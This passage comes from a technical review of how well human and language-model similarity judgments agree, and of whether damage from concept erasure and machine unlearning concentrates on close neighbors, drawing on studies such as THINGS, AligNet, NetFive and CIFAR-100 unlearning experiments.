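The same model did less well on THINGS. Its vectors predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices. Xu and colleagues put the ceiling at 67.7%, so the model covered 56% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling, while FastText covered 30%. However, the model's vectors sorted objects into broad categories, such as animals and food, with about 91% accuracy.

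In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Du and colleagues looked at the properties behind such choices. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices each from ChatGPT-3.5, which was given descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which was given photographs. They fitted SPoSE to each set, as Hebart and colleagues had done with people's choices, and kept 66 dimensions for each model. Many of these dimensions had clear meanings, such as being related to animals, food or transportation.

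Du and colleagues report that people and both models shared 38 of the 66 dimensions. But they counted two dimensions as shared if their correlation was above 0.2, so one could explain as little as 4% of the variation in the other. With a threshold of 0.4, ChatGPT had 31 dimensions that matched a human one and Gemini had 42.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested many more models. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 objects from THINGS. They turned each model's answers into a map, then rotated, shifted and scaled the map to fit the human one as closely as possible. The score was the share of variance in the human map that the fitted map explained.

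Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a high score. Models with better results on general benchmarks also tended to be more human-like, with a correlation of 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models with much weaker benchmark results, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model has more human-like neighborhoods.

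FastText did surprisingly well in this study, although it had done badly in Xu and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that a map of 128 varied objects mostly reflects broad groups, while SimLex requires finer distinctions. A substitute for human ratings that scores well on one test could be a poor choice for another.

### Association and subcategories

FastText scores low on SimLex largely because its vectors don't separate similarity from relatedness well. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.753 on MTurk-771, a set of word pairs that people rated for relatedness. The newer model's vectors predicted both kinds of rating about equally well, with correlations of 0.771 on SimLex and 0.755 on MTurk-771. The problem is therefore less severe in newer models, but a close neighbor in their vectors could still be either similar or merely related.

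*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) gives an example from another set of embeddings, in which "vehicle" was more similar to "car" (0.85) and "headlight" (0.82) than to "sled" (0.70), even though a sled is a vehicle. Human data can cross category boundaries too. In the vectors fitted to people's THINGS choices, "bird" was closer to "bee" (0.92) than to "penguin" (0.82). A designer who wants members of a category therefore needs to check membership separately, whether they use human or model similarities.

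Models also have trouble with subcategories. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to name kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and pasta, and gave eight models the same task. They counted a model's answer as valid if the phrase appeared at least once in a large collection of Italian text. On average, 67% of the answers were valid, ranging from 52% for plants to 85% for foods. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached 82%.

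Many invalid answers followed the pattern of real names. The Llama model produced "white Scotch fir", which isn't a real name in Italian, by analogy with "red fir" and "Douglas fir", which are. Designers who ask language models to suggest neighbors, as Bushipaka and colleagues did for historians, need to check that the suggestions exist. Newer models may invent fewer names, but Pedrotti and colleagues also found low agreement between models and people more generally.

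Human agreement also varied by target. At least 10% of participants agreed on 31 kinds of dog or pasta, but on only one kind of sunflower. For some targets, people may not know enough close neighbors to fill a test.

### Idioms, sarcasm and slang

A model can give human-like ratings on average but still group items differently from people. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 sentences. Half belonged to six types, including idioms, sarcasm and Gen Z slang such as "This food is gas". The other half were altered versions without the relevant trait, such as "The gas is food". People and models answered 40 questions about each sentence, such as how sarcastic or emotional it was, on a 10-point scale.

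The researchers first averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated people's averages with the models'. They then treated each sentence's 40 ratings as coordinates, calculated the distances between sentences, and compared people's distances with the models'. A model could do well on the first comparison and badly on the second if it matched people's average sarcasm rating for idioms but gave the high ratings to the wrong idioms.

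When GPT-4 was given the same instructions as people, its average ratings correlated with theirs at 0.60 to 0.90, and its distances at about 0.50 to 0.85. The correlations were highest for conventional and emotional sentences. For Llama 3.2, a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters, the correlation for distances was 0.32 for idioms, 0.29 for slang and close to zero for sarcasm. In a separate comparison of three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, size made little difference to the distances.

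It is hard to tell how far GPT-4 falls short of people. Bollepally and colleagues report correlations between two groups of people of 0.95 to 1.00 in one study and 0.75 to 0.85 in another, although they describe changing only the models' instructions between the two studies. GPT-4 would fall well below the first range but overlap the second. The distances also come from the models' stated ratings, so they don't show how the models represent slang internally.

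This matters for developers who change a behavior instead of a fact. If they train a chatbot to be less sarcastic, they may want to check that it still understands jokes and idioms. A model's own similarity ratings seem less reliable for identifying related abilities like these than for identifying related everyday objects.

### Does the structure hold across tasks?

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared similarities from three tasks: listing features, choosing between items in triplets and rating pairs. People's similarities had much the same structure in all three tasks, but the structure of language models' similarities changed with the task. This happened even though similarities from one model's triplet choices explained 80% of the variance in those from people's triplet choices.

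These models are several generations old, but similarities in newer ones also depend on context. Xu and colleagues compared the similarities between LLaMA3-70B's vectors after different numbers of examples in the prompt. The similarities after 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with those after one example and at 0.97 with those after 24. A developer who measures internal neighbors with a bare prompt may therefore get a different list from one who includes more context. Human similarity judgments also shift with context, so designers need to keep the task and the prompt constant whichever source they use.

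### Typicality and induction

Language models used to match people's typicality judgments poorly. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Misra and colleagues in which models' scores for statements like "football is a sport" correlated with people's typicality ratings at only 0.24 to 0.41. They also cite a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64, about as well as individual participants' ratings did.

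Studdiford and colleagues found that model placements matched human ones more closely for typical and concrete objects, and less closely for words with several meanings. Human and model neighborhoods are therefore more likely to differ around atypical members of a category, such as penguins, and a good test needs to cover these too.

Models also reproduce many patterns in human induction. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) tested people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on patterns that Osherson and colleagues had described, such as the effects of typicality and diversity. In one experiment, 120 people judged which of two arguments was stronger, from a pool of 792 pairs about mammals, birds and vehicles. GPT-3.5 missed many of the patterns, while GPT-4 matched people on all but one.

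The exception is that added evidence can make people less confident in a conclusion, an effect GPT-4 didn't show. If people learn that flies have a certain property, they may expect bees to have it too. If they then learn that orangutans also have it, they become less confident about bees, because the property no longer seems specific to insects. In the similarity-coverage model, this happens because adding orangutans widens the category the evidence has to cover from insects to animals, and flies and orangutans cover animals poorly.

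Rodriguez and colleagues studied a simpler inference, from a category to its members. They told four models that a category such as birds was "daxable", a made-up property, and asked whether another item was daxable too. The models extended the property to members and withheld it from non-members in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more likely to say yes when the two items were more similar, as measured by people's THINGS choices (correlations of 0.59 to 0.68).

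Some of that correlation arises because the researchers represented a category such as "bird" by the average of its members' vectors, so members tend to be close to it. But among the members alone, the models still favored the more similar ones on average. The researchers also found that the internal activity responsible for these inferences carried information about both membership and similarity, so a model may not have separate mechanisms for the two.

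This complicates the scoring of must-change items. TAXI counts an edit as a failure if the subject doesn't take on the properties of its new category. But people also extend new properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even when they agree that both are birds. If an edited model does the same, it may be reasoning as it did before the edit. A designer can check by putting the same fact in the unedited model's prompt and comparing the answers. Han and colleagues and Rodriguez and colleagues gave models new facts only in prompts, so their results don't show how far the effects of changing the weights would spread.

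### Too much visual detail, or too little

Image models and language models tend to differ from people in opposite ways. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. For 20 million sets of three photographs, they calculated which one the model would treat as the odd one out. They found 70 dimensions that explained its choices and 68 that explained people's. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from the model, judged whether each one reflected appearance, meaning or both.

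Most of the human dimensions reflected meaning, while far more of the model's reflected appearance or a mixture of the two. The four other networks tested had the same bias, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learns from images and text together. Dimensions that seemed to match could also differ. People's animal dimension covered animals consistently, but on the model's version some animals scored low, and cages and mesh scored high.

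Human and model similarities correlated at 0.55. In many triplets, people and the model made the same choice for different reasons. Suppose both group a canary with a parrot, but people do so because both are birds and the model because both are yellow. An intervention that removed canaries might then affect how the model handles lemons. We would not expect this effect from the shared choice or from the items people judge similar to canaries.

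Language models have more trouble with appearance. In Du and colleagues' study, people had dimensions for white, red and black that neither model had. The models instead had narrower groups based on meaning, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA3-70B's vectors failed most often when people's choices depended on color. The seven dimensions with the highest failure rates were all colors, followed by textures and shapes.

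Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because people saw photographs and the language models read words. A description of a telephone may not mention that the one in the picture is red. This difference may also explain why Gemini, which saw the photographs, was closer to people than ChatGPT, while Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from training on images when they tested models with words alone. But a similar divide also appears outside THINGS. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that, across about 4,442 words, models matched people less well on features tied to the senses and movement.

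### Training models toward human similarity

If a model's similarities differ from people's, developers can try to change the model. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with AligNet, a method published in *Nature* in November 2025. Lampinen and Greff (2025), two of the researchers, give an example in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. Most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most image models pick the cat because they give more weight to background color and texture.

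Training directly on the THINGS choices doesn't work well, because THINGS has only a few thousand images. Large models quickly overfit to them and lose earlier skills. The researchers therefore used a second model as a teacher:

1. They took a large image model, SigLIP, and left its weights unchanged. They fitted a linear transformation to its vectors so that the resulting similarities predicted people's choices on THINGS. This teacher matched 61.7% of choices, against a ceiling of 66.7%.
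2. They used the teacher to sort photographs from ImageNet into clusters, then drew millions of triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave the probability that each of the three possible pairs was the most similar.
3. They fine-tuned other image models, the students, to give the same probabilities.

The students are trained to reduce the sum of p log(p/q) over the three pairs, where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives 0.8 to the cat-fox pair and 0.1 to each of the other two. If the student gives 0.3 to cat-fox, 0.6 to fox-starfish and 0.1 to cat-starfish, the sum is 0.61 with natural logarithms. The sum falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Training also penalizes changes to the student's weights, which helps the student keep what it had already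 learned.

The researchers tested the students on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out choices made by 473 people. Some triplets contain three very different things, some three of the same kind, and some two of one kind and one of another. The table gives the range of scores across the models, in percent.

| Triplets | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different things | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
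| Three of the same kind | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 70.4–93.7 | Up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The aligned models could score higher than people because the researchers compared each answer with the majority answer. A model that reliably picks the majority answer scores higher than an average person, who sometimes picks a different one.

Training improved the models' scores most on broad comparisons, where one original model had scored barely above guessing. In the models' representations, photographs of the same kind of thing moved closer together, and photographs from different broad categories moved apart. In one original model, lizards were close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, color or background. After training, they were closer to other animals.

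On triplets of items of the same kind, the models stayed below human agreement, and the best score didn't change. These distinctions matter most for a side-effect test, since its closest items will often be of the same kind as the target. AligNet therefore makes a model's broad neighborhoods more human-like but may not do the same for its nearest neighbors.

The aligned models also did better on other tasks. When they learned new categories from one photograph each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image models often get wrong. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that their models don't account for how context affects similarity, that judgments differ between people and cultures, and that human judgments contain mistakes a technical system shouldn't necessarily copy. They expect the approach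 to help language models too, but they tested it only on image models.

### Whose neighbors should a test use?

These differences support an argument against using human similarity ratings to choose side-effect tests. An intervention changes a model's weights, which don't depend on what people find similar. If developers removed knowledge of lizards from the original model in the AligNet study, the damage might spread to the plants and fruits that the model represents as similar to lizards. Tests chosen using human ratings would cover snakes and turtles instead, and would miss that damage. On this view, human ratings are useful only to the extent that they happen to match the model's internal structure.

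The opposing argument is that a test should find the damage that matters to users. Someone who gets good answers about robins will probably trust the model about sparrows, because people generalize between similar things. A wrong answer about sparrows could then do more harm than one about something the user would have checked anyway. Human similarity judgments show where people are likely to extend their trust, whether or not the model groups things the same way.

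This second argument applies better to misplaced trust than to surprise. People wouldn't be very surprised if a model that could no longer recognize lizards also struggled with snakes. They would be much more surprised if it could no longer recognize a fern, but human similarity ratings would rank ferns low among the concepts to test. Testing only the concepts that people rate as similar would therefore miss some of the failures that users find strangest.

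The two arguments also require different evidence. For the first, developers can modify a model and measure where damage occurs. The second depends on what users rely on, which similarity ratings suggest but don't establish. A designer could include items that are close to the target only for people, only in the model, or for both, and report the damage to each group separately. Finding no damage to the items close only for people would still be useful, because users are likely to depend on them.

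Researchers could test the first argument directly using the aligned models that Muttenthaler and colleagues released for AligNet, by removing the concept of lizards from the original and aligned versions of the same model and comparing the side effects. If damage depends on distance between the model's vectors, the removal should affect more plants in the original model and more animals in the aligned one. If it affects the same items in both, that distance would be a weaker guide to damage than the first argument assumes.

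## Does damage fall mainly on close neighbors?

Designers fill side-effect tests with close neighbors because they expect the worst damage there. Checking this requires measuring both close and distant items after the same intervention. EraseBench can't be used for this comparison because Amara and colleagues tested only concepts related to the erased one. Several other studies measured both, and in most of them close items were damaged much more than distant ones. But distant items are so numerous that they can still account for most of the errors. None of the studies measured closeness by asking people.

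### Erasing one concept at a time

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how erasing each of 25 concepts affected the others. Their dataset, NetFive, contains five groups of five ImageNet concepts: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Stable Diffusion drew 500 pictures of each concept before and after every erasure. A picture counted as a success if the right concept was among a classifier's five best guesses. The impact of erasing concept e on concept j is

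Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − G_e(j),

where G₀(j) is the original model's success rate for j, and G_e(j) is the rate after the erasure of e. For example, if the rate for Border collies falls from 98% to 70% after developers erase another breed, the impact is 28 points. The impacts for all pairs form a matrix, with a row for each erased concept and a column for each tested one.

After Bui and colleagues erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, its success rate fell to zero. The rates for the other four dogs also dropped significantly, while those for most vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment barely changed. The other rows showed the same pattern, as did a newer version of Stable Diffusion. Erasing four concepts from outside the dataset (Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns and nudity) had little effect on most of the 25 concepts in it. However, when the researchers measured success by the classifier's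 confidence or by only its first guess, they found weak effects on distant concepts too.

Damage also depended on what the model produced in place of the erased concept. The model kept its other concepts better when the prompt for an English springer produced a Clumber spaniel than when it produced something unrelated or what an empty prompt would produce. The strongest effects stayed within the group in every case.

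The way Bui and colleagues chose the groups may exaggerate the pattern. They generated 500 pictures of an English springer and counted how often other concepts appeared among the classifier's ten best guesses. The Clumber spaniel appeared 315 times and the Border collie 39 times, so the group includes both. The neighbors are therefore concepts that the classifier tends to confuse. A slightly distorted spaniel can drop out of the top five because many other breeds look similar, while an equally distorted church resembles fewer other concepts. Some of the apparent damage to neighbors could therefore come from the classifier rather than the generator.

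### Oboes and bell cotes

Almost every erasure, even of a distant concept, made the model worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes, the small structures that hold church bells. The original model had drawn them successfully only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. In the newer version of Stable Diffusion, the two fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector.

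One possible explanation is that every erasure slightly degrades all pictures. A good picture of a school bus can get a little worse and still pass, but many pictures of oboes are already close to failing. A designer who erased a spaniel and tested only dogs would miss this damage. Few people would call an oboe similar to a spaniel, so human similarity ratings wouldn't lead the designer to test oboes.

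### Asymmetric damage

The matrix is asymmetric, meaning that erasing one concept can harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first. Tversky reported that people's similarity ratings also depend on the direction of comparison, but the two asymmetries may have different causes.

Damage could be asymmetric even if closeness were symmetric. Suppose the damage to a concept equals its closeness to the erased concept multiplied by its fragility. If an oboe and a trombone have a closeness of 0.5, and their fragilities are 80 and 20 points, erasing the trombone lowers the oboe's success rate by 40 points, but erasing the oboe lowers the trombone's by only 10. Nosofsky explained asymmetric human similarity judgments in a similar way, with bias toward an item in place of fragility. Chance can also make measured damage asymmetric, since a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about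 2 points when measured on 500 pictures.

To test for a shared cause, researchers could collect ratings of the same concepts in both directions. The five groups contain only 50 pairs, so one set of people could rate every pair in one direction and another set could rate them in reverse. The researchers would then estimate each concept's fragility from the damage to it when unrelated concepts are erased, and each erasure's strength from its average effect. After removing both from the matrix, they could check whether the remaining asymmetries match those in people's ratings.

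A match would show only a correlation. Researchers could get stronger evidence by training the generator on more pictures of one concept and checking whether the corrected asymmetry changed as that concept became more prominent. Any effect may be small, since the asymmetry in human ratings is itself small and hard to reproduce.

### Erasing 25 concepts at once

Damage was much less local when Bui and colleagues erased all 25 concepts together. They used the ImageNet hierarchy and web searches to choose 25 concepts similar to the erased ones, and also tested 50 others. With ESD, an erasure method that fine-tunes the generator, the average success rate fell from 98% to 61% for the similar concepts and from 96% to 78% for the others. The table shows some of the concepts, in groups of five.

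| Tested concepts | Before | After ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the erased dogs, such as the Chihuahua and red fox | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| Similar to the erased instruments, such as the guitar and cello | 98.8 | 33.4 |
| Similar to the erased equipment, such as the laptop and television | 92.0 | 21.6 |
| Furniture | 96.8 | 64.6 |
| Fruit | 100.0 | 81.6 |

Furniture lost 32 points, while the animals similar to the erased dogs lost fewer than 6. Closeness predicted the average difference between the two sets but not the damage to particular groups. With UCE, the method that barely damaged neighbors in EraseBench, success rates fell to nearly zero for every group. A test designed for one erasure may therefore be too narrow for a model with many erased concepts.

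### Retraining as the reference

The NetFive study compares each modified model with the original. For unlearning, this can count legitimate changes as damage. If developers delete half of an image classifier's training pictures of couches, even a model trained from scratch on the remaining data would recognize new couches less well, because it would have seen fewer of them. An unlearning method shouldn't be penalized for the same decline.

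Dolgova and Stich compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data. In their experiment with couches, the retrained model recognized 49.6% of new couches, while a model unlearned by gradient ascent recognized 31.0%. Only the difference of 18.6 points counts as a side effect. They call this unnecessary loss collateral forgetting, and describe it as localized when it concentrates near the deleted data.

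Retraining the classifier took about 26 minutes, so the comparison was practical. Retraining a large language model for the same purpose rarely is. Fact editing has no obvious equivalent, unless someone rewrites the training data to say, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in New York. In these cases, developers have to use the original model as the reference and decide in advance which changes are acceptable.

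### Why gradient ascent harms close items

Dolgova and Stich derived their formula for the extra error from linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying an item's vector x by a vector of weights θ. The model's error is its prediction minus the correct value. Gradient ascent repeatedly changes the weights to increase the squared error on the forgotten item f. Each step adds

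2η·r_f·x_f

to the weights, where η is the step size, r_f is the current error on f, and x_f is its vector. The prediction for another item q therefore changes by 2η·r_f·(x_q·x_f). If the two vectors are at right angles, their inner product x_q·x_f is zero and nothing happens to q. The more they line up, the more q changes.

Suppose all vectors have length 1, so that the inner product is the cosine. Each step then multiplies the error on f by 1 + 2η, and after T steps the error on q is

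e_q + cos(q, f)·[(1 + 2η)^T − 1]·e_f,

where e_q and e_f are the original errors. With many training examples, these two errors are almost uncorrelated, and removing one example barely changes the retrained model. The expected extra squared error on q, compared with retraining, is therefore approximately

cos(q, f)²·[(1 + 2η)^T − 1]²·σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. With η = 0.05 and ten steps, the term in brackets is 1.59. An item with a cosine of 0.9 gets an extra squared error of 2.06σ², and one with a cosine of 0.3 gets 0.23σ², a ninefold difference.

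Because the formula squares the cosine, an item with a cosine of −0.9 is damaged as much as one with a cosine of 0.9, although a list of nearest neighbors would rank the first item last. The damage curve also has a different shape from Shepard's law. For vectors of length 1 separated by a straight-line distance d, the cosine equals 1 − d²/2, so damage is proportional to (1 − d²/2)². This curve is flat near the target and falls fastest at a distance of about 0.8, while Shepard's curve falls fastest at the target. If a real model behaved this way, a designer should put more items at middle distances than they would under Shepard's law.

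Dolgova and Stich also analyzed unlearning with random labels, which trains the model on wrong answers for the forgotten items. With several forgotten items, the effect on q depends on how much of q's vector lies in the span of the forgotten items' vectors. Further training on every retained item can repair the damage to those items, but not necessarily to new items nearby. That repair may help explain why Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues found so little damage to similar images.

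### Forgetting half the couches

Dolgova and Stich used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, for their experiments with image classifiers. They had a model unlearn half of the couch photographs. The table shows how far this model's accuracy was above or below the retrained model's, in percentage points.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|
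| Gradient ascent | −1.3 | −33.1 | −18.6 |
| Influence unlearning | −0.3 | −25.0 | −17.6 |
| Random labels | −5.3 | −11.4 | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | −5.8 | −4.5 | +9.0 |

Gradient ascent made the model fail on a third of the retained couch images, though it barely lowered average accuracy across all retained images. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the deleted examples affected the weights and reverses that effect, lowered the average even less but harmed accuracy on couches nearly as much. When the researchers deleted 90% of the couch images, influence unlearning lowered accuracy on the rest by 81.2 points. The general pattern held for five other classes, including apples and sharks, and for a different type of model trained on photographs of house numbers.

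Fine-tuning is an exception, since it hurt retained couches slightly less than retained images in general. It does not directly push the model away from the deleted images, so there is less reason to expect the damage to concentrate around them.

The table also shows why a high rate of damage near the target doesn't mean most damage is there. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, 500 per class, so 250 of the 49,750 retained images were couches. Gradient ascent caused about 650 extra errors on retained images, only about 83 of them on couches. The rate of extra errors was nearly 30 times as high for couches as for other images, yet almost seven-eighths of the extra errors were on other classes. A small test of close neighbors detects damage efficiently, but it can't measure the total.

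Some of those other images probably had vectors close to those of couches, where the differences from retraining were largest. The researchers used their one-step check of how far the first damage spreads to choose a neighborhood of about 1,000 images, with cosine similarities to the average forgotten couch above roughly 0.75. At most 250 of these could be couches, so at least three-quarters came from other classes. A designer who tested only the target's class would have missed most of the neighborhood.

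### Aquarium fish and other fish

Retain–forget entanglement means that the data to keep and the data to forget are closely connected in a model. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this by splitting the retained data into an adjacent set and a remote set. In one experiment, a CIFAR-100 classifier had to forget aquarium fish. The adjacent set contained the other four kinds of fish, and the remote set the remaining 95 classes. The table shows accuracy on new images.

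| Model | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 62.3 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| The researchers' method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

DELETE, a method designed for removing whole classes, almost eliminated the model's ability to recognize other fish but lowered accuracy elsewhere by only 3 points. Gradient ascent produced a similar but smaller difference. When used to make another model forget dogs, gradient ascent cut accuracy on other mammals from 95.0% to 16.6% and on everything else from 93.3% to 75.9%.

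However, these differences may have little to do with similarity. The classifier gave broad labels, so the correct answer for an aquarium fish, a shark or a ray was always "fish". If a method makes the model fail on aquarium fish by stopping it from answering "fish", the model will fail on sharks too. An experiment with photographs of faces suggests this happens. A model sorted the faces into four classes by gender and smile, and the researchers had it forget part of one class. Gradient ascent and DELETE both reduced accuracy on the rest of that class from 89.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other three classes rose slightly.

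An experiment with text partly separates the effect of closeness from that of a shared label. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to call toxic sentences about LGBTQ people normal, then had it unlearn those examples. With an unlearning method called SalUn, accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people fell from 95.5% to 57.6%, while accuracy on all other sentences fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%. Many of those other sentences were also labeled normal, so the shared label is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But a model that calls more sentences toxic will also get more toxic sentences right, and those gains could hide some of the harm to the other sentences.

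Cheng and colleagues also wanted the lowest possible accuracy on the forgotten data, rather than the accuracy a retrained model would have. A model retrained without aquarium fish might still recognize many of them as fish from what it had learned about the other four kinds. Pushing accuracy to nearly zero requires a larger change, which probably causes more damage to close neighbors.

The paper's own method shows that such damage is avoidable. It first unlearns the target while protecting the remote set, then trains on the adjacent set in a direction chosen to leave the other two sets mostly unchanged. Other fish lost less accuracy than everything else, but the method had trained on these neighbors to protect them.

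### Changing the model and keeping the data

In all of these experiments, close and distant items differ in more than closeness. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, avoided this problem by keeping the data the same and changing the model. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, using a special procedure for a share of the training steps that varied between models from 0% to 100%. In those steps, articles about biology could change only a small group of parameters, while some other articles trained the model with that group switched off. The larger the share, the further apart the model's vectors for biology and other subjects were.

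They then applied three unlearning methods to biology in each model and compared the side effects at the same level of forgetting. With two methods, the ordinary model's loss on unrelated text was about four times that of the most separated models. With the third, it was 1.3 times as high, a difference small enough to be noise. This is the most direct evidence that shared structure in a model causes damage, although the training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models.

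Unlearning biology did more damage on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, which the researchers counted as adjacent to biology, than on unrelated ones. This may be partly because the unlearning methods trained the model on unrelated articles to protect them, but never on adjacent ones. With one of the methods, separating biology from other subjects also reduced the damage on adjacent articles about fourfold.

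### Close by whose measure?

The studies use several definitions of closeness, and none of them comes from similarity ratings.

| Study | What counts as close | Reference for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | Concepts that a classifier confuses with the target | Original model |
| Saha and colleagues | Similar CLIP vectors, or few differences in attributes | Original model |
| Dolgova and Stich | Similar vectors in the tested model, or the same class | Retrained model |
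| Cheng and colleagues | The same broad class or social group | Original model |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Related Wikipedia topics | Original model |

People would probably agree with many of these groupings. Anyone asked for things similar to an English springer would name other dogs, so a test based on human ratings would have caught much of the damage in the NetFive study, but so would a list of dog breeds from WordNet. These studies support testing close neighbors, but they don't show that human ratings are the best way to find them. To show that, researchers would have to find cases where human ratings and other measures disagree and check which one picks out the more damaged items.

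The biology experiment also suggests that no human measure alone could predict how large the damage will be. With one method, damage to adjacent subjects differed about fourfold between models, but people's opinion of how close medicine is to biology is the same whichever of the six models is being tested. Human ratings might rank subjects correctly by risk, but developers would still have to test each model to measure the damage.

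## What predicts damage that closeness in meaning misses?

Erasing a breed of dog made an image generator worse at drawing oboes, which closeness in meaning doesn't explain. Researchers have looked for other predictors of damage in language models, including the wording of a question, how training on an item would change the model's parameters, and how easily the model forgets an item regardless of what it is learning. Some of these predict damage that closeness in meaning misses, but several of the strongest results don't apply to must-stay items.

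### Questions with the same form

Chang and Lee had language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters unlearn ten famous people, using 150 questions like "When was J. K. Rowling born?" They then tested three kinds of neighbor: people in the same profession, people whose Wikipedia pages linked to and from the target's, and questions with the same form as the forgotten ones, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

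To compare the form of two questions, they first had GPT-4o replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder. They then counted the fewest single-character changes (insertions, deletions or substitutions) that would turn one question into the other, and calculated

similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer question.

Two questions had the same form if they scored at least 0.75. Questions in the other two sets had to score 0.4 or less against the forgotten ones. For example, turning "When was {X} born?" into "Where was {X} born?" takes 2 character changes, and the longer question has 19 characters, so the similarity is 0.89. "When did {X} die?" scores 0.61 against the first question, which is too low to count as the same form and too high for the other two sets. The measure ignores meaning, so a question about a place can have the same form as one about a date.

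Chang and Lee kept only the questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 by averaging four measures, including the probability of the correct answer and how many of that answer's words the model produced. They also adjusted the four unlearning methods so that each made the model forget the targets about equally well. The table shows the drop in score as a percentage of the original. NPO is a gentler variant of gradient ascent, IDK trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, and DPO trains it to prefer a refusal to its old answer.

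| Method | Same profession | Linked people | Same question form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43 | 42 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| IDK | 74 | 72 | 77 |
| DPO | 70 | 76 | 82 |

With every method, scores fell the most on questions with the same form. But scores on the other neighbors also fell by at least 42%, so a designer who tested only people in the same profession would still have found severe damage.

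The result did not hold in a second experiment, which used TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. With three of the methods, questions with the same form lost less than other questions about authors (for example, 35% compared with 42% for gradient ascent). With NPO, the two groups lost about the same. Each group had only 34 questions, so chance may explain some of this.

### Is it the wording or the fact?

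If shared wording caused the extra damage, rewording the questions should remove it. Chang and Lee had GPT-4o paraphrase both the questions that had the same form as the forgotten ones and those that didn't, then tested the unlearned models again. After gradient ascent, the questions that originally had the same form lost 56%, and the others lost 49%. Across the four methods, the gap was between 2 and 9 points.

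However, the two groups scored almost the same after gradient ascent, 0.310 and 0.313. The first group lost more because it started higher, at 0.702 compared with 0.617. If unlearning pushes scores on all such questions down to a similar level, the group that starts higher will always appear more damaged.

Chang and Lee conclude from the remaining gap that the damage also depends on meaning. Questions about the birth dates of Rowling and Mandela are similar in meaning as well as wording, because both ask for a birth date. Human judges might rate a novelist and a president as quite different but still rate the two facts as similar. The experiment is therefore better evidence against choosing neighbors by comparing the people the facts are about than against using human similarity judgments in general.

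Chang and Lee also used the forgotten question forms to ask about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. After gradient ascent, scores for these four groups fell by 79% to 84%, compared with 51% for people. Few people would call a company similar to a novelist, so form seems to matter more than subject here. But Chang and Lee didn't ask differently worded questions about companies for comparison, and the models may have known less about companies than about famous people. The paper also lists identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO in all four groups, which suggests a copying error.

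Questions with the same form are also useful for training. With the more effective of two training methods, scores on these questions fell by 47% on average when the retain set contained them, compared with 61% to 62% when it contained people in the same profession or linked people. Training on same-form questions also protected the other two kinds of neighbor about as well as training on those neighbors did.

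### What gradient similarity measures

Wording and subject are properties of the questions. Gradient similarity instead measures how the model would change. An item's gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, which gives how quickly the error on that item rises as the parameter increases. Gradient ascent unlearns an item f by moving the parameters a small step along f's gradient, g_f. The error on another item q then changes by approximately

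η·(g_q · g_f),

where η is the size of the step and g_q is q's gradient.

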